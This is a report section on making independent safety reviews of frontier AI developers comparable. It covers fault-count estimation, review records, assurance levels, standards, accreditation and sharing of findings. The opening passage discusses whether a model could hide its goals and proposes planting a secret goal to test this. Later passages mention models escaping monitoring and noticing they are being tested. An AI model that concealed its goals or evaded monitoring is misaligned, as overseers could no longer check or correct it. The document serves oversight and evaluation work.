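The dispute over whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals is the best example of a factual conflict. METR and Anthropic were discussing the same claim about the same model, and METR had read the unredacted report. Anthropic thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide its goals, while METR thought the evidence wasn't strong enough to say. One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic hadn't used strong methods, such as further training, to test how well the model could conceal its intentions. An experiment could train a copy of the model to pursue a secret goal and give it to testers who don't know what the goal is. Anthropic's claim would be in doubt if they failed to find it. Finding it would give METR less reason for doubt, though a planted goal might be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

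## What reviews need in common for safety to be measured across them

Suppose two reviewers test the same developer's safeguards. Reviewer A records 12 faults and reviewer B records 10, with 4 on both lists, so together they have found 18 different faults. The developer can use the overlap to estimate how many faults remain, which it couldn't do with only one list.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

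The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Here A's 12 faults are the marked fish. B found 4 of them, or a third. If B finds a third of all faults, its 10 findings are a third of the total:

12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

About 12 faults are therefore still unseen. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four matches. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from about 30 faults to about 28, with a 95% range from 18, the number already known, to about 41.

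The result also depends heavily on what counts as the same fault. Suppose A writes that a filter misses harmful requests hidden in computer code, and B writes that it misses requests written in Python. If the reviewers decide that 2 of their 4 matches are really different faults, the estimate doubles to 60, with 40 unseen. If they find 2 more matches, it falls to 20, with only 4 unseen. They need to agree on a definition before they start. One workable rule is to count two failures as the same fault if a single fix would remove both, although people often can't tell whether it would until they try it.

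A blind spot that both reviewers share makes the estimate too low. Suppose the developer has another 15 faults in an internal system that neither reviewer may open. The true total is 45, but both lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30. The developer would expect 12 unseen faults but have 27.

Faults that are merely hard to find also make the formula underestimate the total. Suppose there are 40 faults, of which 10 are easy (each reviewer finds 90% of them) and 30 are hard (each finds 10%). Each reviewer finds about 12, and about 8 appear on both lists because the reviewers mostly find the same easy ones. Together they find about 16 different faults. The formula estimates a total of about 17, which suggests that they missed only one or two, when they actually missed about 24.

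The estimate can also be too high if the developer fixes the faults A found before B arrives, because B can't find them again and the overlap shrinks. If A tests only for help with biological weapons and B only for help with hacking, they will have no findings in common and the formula divides by zero. The method therefore works only for duplicate overlap, and only if neither reviewer has read the other's findings.

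### The minimum record

Each of these errors comes from something the two reviewers didn't record or didn't agree on. The table lists the minimum both would need to record.

| Field | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Exact version, provider and settings; which filters and monitors were active | B tests a system in which the developer has already fixed A's faults |
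| Threat | Who or what might cause harm, how, and with what resources | Reviews of different dangers look like a disagreement |
| Access | Systems, documents and staff available, and any earlier findings the reviewer had read | A copied finding or a shared blind spot looks like confirmation |
| Effort | Staff time, number of attempts, tools and computing power | A short search looks like a safe model |
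| Scoring rule | What counts as one fault or one success, and who or what judged it | Nobody can tell which faults match |
| Uncertainty | Number of tests, margin of error, known error rate of the judge | Noise looks like a difference |
| Severity | A grade on a common scale, with the reason for it | Twelve nuisances look worse than one disaster |
| Date | When testing began and ended | Readers apply an old result to a new model |
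| What the reviewer could not check | Each gap, and the reason for it | Readers take silence for a clean result |

Most of these fields have precedents. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a verification record name the version, the permitted uses, the controls in scope and the elements left out, and that the finding apply only within those limits. *Audit Cards* (2025) adds the auditors' expertise and background, which would help show whether two reviewers have the same training. But auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, according to field scans cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), so two reports on one developer may well record different things.

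The first field needs more than the model's name. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, for example because one provider has compressed it to save money. The guide also recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were on, how much reasoning the model could do before answering, and any remarks by the model that it was being tested.

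A record of an evaluator's effort needs to show which questions they used to adjust their prompts, as well as how many days they spent. Evaluators usually adjust prompts until the model performs well, and if they do this on the same questions they report, the score will be too high. The network's guide therefore suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final result. If the record leaves out which questions were used, a careful evaluator could look worse than a careless one with an inflated score.

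Severity is the hardest field to make uniform. California's legal threshold for a catastrophe could define the top grade, but most faults fall far below it. To make grades comparable, every reviewer could grade the same 20 written cases. If one reviewer usually grades them a step higher than another, readers can allow for that when they compare the real findings. The estimate of unseen faults is also not much use if it mixes rude answers with escapes from monitoring. Splitting the lists by grade would separate them, but a grade might then have only one fault that appears on both reviewers' lists, too few for a reliable estimate.

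*Evaluation Cards*, the EvalEval Coalition's format for presenting test results, treats every absent field as "a claim not made". This is a good rule for readers, but safety reviewers should also explain why a field is absent. A test may be missing because the reviewers ran out of time or because the developer refused it, and only a refusal is something a regulator might want to ask about.

Two reviews will rarely match on all nine fields. When they don't, the record at least shows which difference might explain the results.

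### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a shorter way to express some of this. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence a review supports, based on the reviewers' access and how much they rely on the company's own claims.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model, can turn off some of its filters, and see a little non-public information. They mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but would probably miss an undisclosed model or a policy that staff ignore. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that the audit costs $300,000 to $600,000.

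An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read records of decisions, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They also verify that the model they tested is the one in use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

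At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor stays for years and can examine any system, process or decision. The auditors have full access to every model's internals and continuous access to internal messages relevant to safety, and someone other than the developer pays them. They would detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs, as long as the monitoring equipment is sound.

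AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who think the company will cheat if it can. It adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. This is the level at which they explicitly call for verification by several teams with no shared dependencies, so they treat independent duplicate review as a protection against deception rather than a routine requirement.

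The levels are a proposal. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. Either of these two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures how confident auditors are in their conclusion, so a review can reach a high level and still find that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Suppose an AAL-1 review of one developer finds no faults and an AAL-2 review of another finds six. The second developer may easily be the safer one, because the shallower review could have missed faults in the first. Publishing the level next to the number of faults would discourage readers from penalizing developers whose faults came to light because they accepted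 a deeper review.

Reviews don't always fit one level. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, which is long enough for AAL-2, and deep access to code and training records. But its agreement covers four claims about subversion, not the company's wider security or release decisions, so calling the review AAL-2 would overstate its breadth. The level is a useful summary, but readers would still need the detailed record of access.

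### Standards in use and standards on offer

Several groups are working on other parts of the record. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, that mainly covers the conditions of a review. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, says it discloses which configurations of a model it could use, states publicly if its access was inadequate, and accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable findings. If the public report leaves anything out, SecureBio says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

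Transluce is applying AEF-1 to its working conditions at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the forum's launch included speakers from METR, RAND and AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, but this doesn't show that those organizations have adopted the standard.

STREAM is a checklist for the reports that developers publish about their models. Its first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers only tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of what they consider exemplary reporting. They consulted 23 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Those reports predate STREAM, so any gaps in them don't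 show that the developers rejected it.

The standards from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are further along, but they cover how an organisation manages its AI rather than how safe its models are. ISO/IEC 42001 is for AI management systems, meaning the organisation's policies and procedures for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems. A certificate can show that a company has a procedure for assessing risk and uses it, but two certified developers could have models that pose very different levels of danger.

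In the United States, CAISI has invited public comment on its draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, according to NIST. The international network built on that draft for its own guide, completed in July 2026. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, so the guide is probably the closest thing governments have to an agreed method.

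The guide covers only tests that software can grade, mostly of what a model knows or can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model makes its users more dangerous. This excludes most of the work that METR, Apollo and the government institutes do at frontier developers, although the network says many of the guide's practices also apply to agents.

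NIST has also outlined a broader standard for testing AI. Because the methods change so quickly, NIST doesn't plan to prescribe any, and the draft would instead help organisations design their own approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose models, whose risks differ from those of narrower systems. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

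*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards body CEN, reviews current ways of checking whether AI meets requirements. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring its signatories to show that their evaluations are reproducible, measure what they are meant to measure, and provide evidence about behaviour outside the test. But two evaluations can meet these conditions and still use different scoring rules.

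| Document | What it makes uniform | Status | What two reviews could still do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Confidence, based on access and reliance on the company | Proposed | Scoring and severity |
| AEF-1 | Independence, access and disclosure | Adopted by SecureBio; used by Transluce at OpenAI | Tests and severity |
| STREAM | Reporting of chemical and biological tests | Proposed; voluntary | Everything about other risks |
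| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Management procedures and the bodies that certify them | Published | Tests of the model |
| CAISI's draft | Automated benchmark tests | Released for comment | Reviews of companies |
| International network's guide | Automated tests of models | Agreed by a network of ten members; voluntary | Tests of agents and safeguards |
| NIST's outline | Overall approach to testing | Proposed | Specific methods |
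| CEN's report | Nothing; it reviews existing practice | Published | Everything |
| EU Code of Practice | Basic quality of evaluations | Binding on nobody, but most large developers signed | Scoring rules |

Together, the documents would cover most of the nine fields. The main exception is severity, since none of them seems to provide a scale that both a biology lab and a reviewer of agent monitoring could use.

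Whether a common record helps is also worth testing. NIST (2026) has published an approach to evaluating the impact of AI standards. In a simple version, researchers would give readers pairs of reviews, include the record for half of the readers, and ask them all which pairs really conflict. If the readers with the record did no better, evaluators could stop filling it in.

### Training to the test

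The simplest way to make reviews comparable would be for every reviewer to run the same test, but the main objection is that developers would then train their models to pass it. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the 500 dangerous requests in a standard test. The developer trains it on similarly worded requests until it refuses 98% of those in the test, but it still refuses only 70% of dangerous requests phrased differently. Five reviewers would all report 98%, and the misleading figure would seem more reliable because they agreed.

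This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Standard tests also become less useful without any gaming. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well.

One option is to standardise the reporting and let the methods vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar distinction within a single evaluation. It says graders should always score answers by the same criteria, but evaluators may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model can do.

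Burnat and Davidson simulated tricks that a company could use to game its results. A scoring rule fixed in advance would stop a company from picking the most favourable definition of a measure. A record of the sample size would show when a company had cut its sample to hide an exaggeration, but somebody would also have to reject the report.

Common reporting does not help catch companies that are honest only when an audit is scheduled. In the simulations, even an auditor who would check every round after a suspicious result misses them, because the scheduled rounds never look suspicious. Reviewers therefore need to vary their timing as well as their methods, though it is hard to keep dates secret when developers announce their releases and reviewers need to work on site.

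If one evaluator makes 100 automated attacks on a safeguard and another spends a month designing a single attack, their results aren't comparable, and good records can only make that clear. A mix of shared and independent testing seems better than either alone. Each reviewer could spend perhaps a fifth of its time on a common set of secret tasks and the rest on its own methods. Results on the common tasks would show which reviewers are strict and which are lenient, and reviewers could use their own methods to look for faults that those tasks miss.

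Keeping tasks secret is feasible, at least for tests of models. SecureBio withholds some tasks from everyone and compares a model's results on them with its results on the others. If a model scores 85% on tasks that outsiders have seen and 60% on equally hard tasks that they haven't, it has probably learned the tasks they have seen. SecureBio also reports only overall scores, so that developers can't tell which tasks to work on. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google in which the company can't see the evaluator's prompts, so an evaluator could reuse them on the next model.

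Filling in a common record can also become an empty exercise. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation will turn into a commodity, with streamlined checklists replacing scientific work. A reviewer could fill in all nine fields correctly and still have asked the wrong question, so someone has to read the reviews as well as collect them.

### Who would keep the standard

Running the standard involves deciding who may use it, recording what reviewers find, and checking their work. One organisation could do all three, but it might be reluctant to conclude later that a reviewer it had approved was incompetent.

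Accreditation would cover the first job. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators take independent proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do, with some of the tests hidden among their ordinary work. The hidden tests would work much like Gujarat's back-checks. Approval would apply only to particular kinds of work, so an organisation qualified to assess AI tutors in schools couldn't automatically assess hacking. The test method would need approval too, because even a skilled evaluator can use a bad test.

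Accreditation of AI evaluators is still mostly a plan. Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation, write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for it exist. ISO/IEC 42006 covers only certifiers of management systems. California is due to write criteria for its designated verifiers by 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would create federal licences. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a pilot programme that lets the state select up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. If these schemes set different criteria, reviewers will need several accreditations and the results may still not be comparable. A shared proficiency test would be a cheap way to avoid the worst of these problems.

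The second job needs a shared register of findings and fixes. Each entry would give the minimum record for one fault, the date of any fix and the name of whoever retested it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes something close to this for the findings, with standard flaw reports sent to a coordination centre that passes them to everyone affected. The argument for sending reports to other developers is that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones.

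A register would let readers count how often different reviewers' findings match, which the public accounts of the reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow. It would also show which repairs haven't been verified. The monitoring faults that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI in the summer, for example, would be listed as "patched, not independently retested" until an outside reviewer retested them. Listing each review before it starts would limit reviewer shopping.

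For the third job, Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues both draw on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the proposed "auditor of auditors". Kalkar and colleagues propose an equivalent body for AI that would examine some reviews at random, some because the stakes are high, and some after credible complaints. It would accept each review, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. A reviewer whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one that failed repeatedly would temporarily receive no new assignments.

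Suppose this body inspects 10% of reviews at random and recognises a bad one 70% of the time. If an evaluator does five bad reviews a year, the body has about a 30% chance of catching at least one. Inspecting 30% of reviews raises that chance to 69%. The higher rate might be feasible because the field has only a few dozen organisations. But in such a small field, the inspectors would often be checking former colleagues.

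The PCAOB gets its money from compulsory fees on the companies and brokers whose auditors it oversees, and can take legal action against those that don't pay. An AI version would need a similar law to avoid depending on goodwill. Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval. They think it could adapt faster than a government agency, which seems plausible given how quickly models change.

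Every reviewer could follow the standard and still miss the same fault, and inspecting the paperwork would not reveal this. The body should therefore also study serious incidents at developers that had recently passed a review. If the reviewers had access to the relevant system and missed the fault, their methods need improvement, but if none of them had access, the agreements on access need to change.

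Rotating reviewers would provide another check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends considering rotation because assessors can become too familiar with a developer. If successive reviewers also used the same record and severity scale, researchers could measure the differences between them, much as economists did with state and federal bank examiners. The comparison would be less reliable because an AI developer changes more in a year than a bank does.

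### What to share and with whom

Attackers would want to steal a register of every frontier developer's unfixed faults. Even one entry could help them if it explained how to get past a filter. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

Reviewers need details to find matches between reviews, and other developers need to know about a fault before they can fix it. UK AISI reports that members of the international network did not settle what to share, because openness about methods can conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. It expects less conflict for harmless capabilities and public benchmarks.

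Different readers need different amounts of detail. The public could see the number of faults, their severity, the assurance level and whether anyone had retested the fixes. The reviewers and the register's staff would see the full descriptions. Other developers would get a warning if their models might have the same weakness. The public needs only three numbers (12, 10 and 4) to estimate the unseen faults, and publishing them would not help a hacker.

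Somebody still has to decide that 4 of the faults match. To reduce the risk of a leak, a small team could compare the two lists inside the developer's offices and take away only the counts. Companies considering a merger already use such "clean teams" to compare secrets before they know whether the deal will go through. Some technical methods also let an evaluator run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one of these with the nonprofit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that weren't in public use.

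The developer shouldn't control the only copy of the record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes can undermine the review's independence or credibility. It would be sensible for the reviewer to file the complete record before the developer requests redactions from the public version. The register's staff could then see what the developer had removed, and whether it was a trade secret or something embarrassing.

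Secrecy about a fault should also have a time limit. The register's operator could publish the details once someone has retested the fix, or after 90 days if the developer has done nothing. A deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry, but publishing would be reckless if the fault could help someone make a biological weapon and nobody knows how to fix it. In those cases the operator would need to tell a regulator that can restrict the model, because neither publishing the fault nor keeping it secret would make anyone safer.
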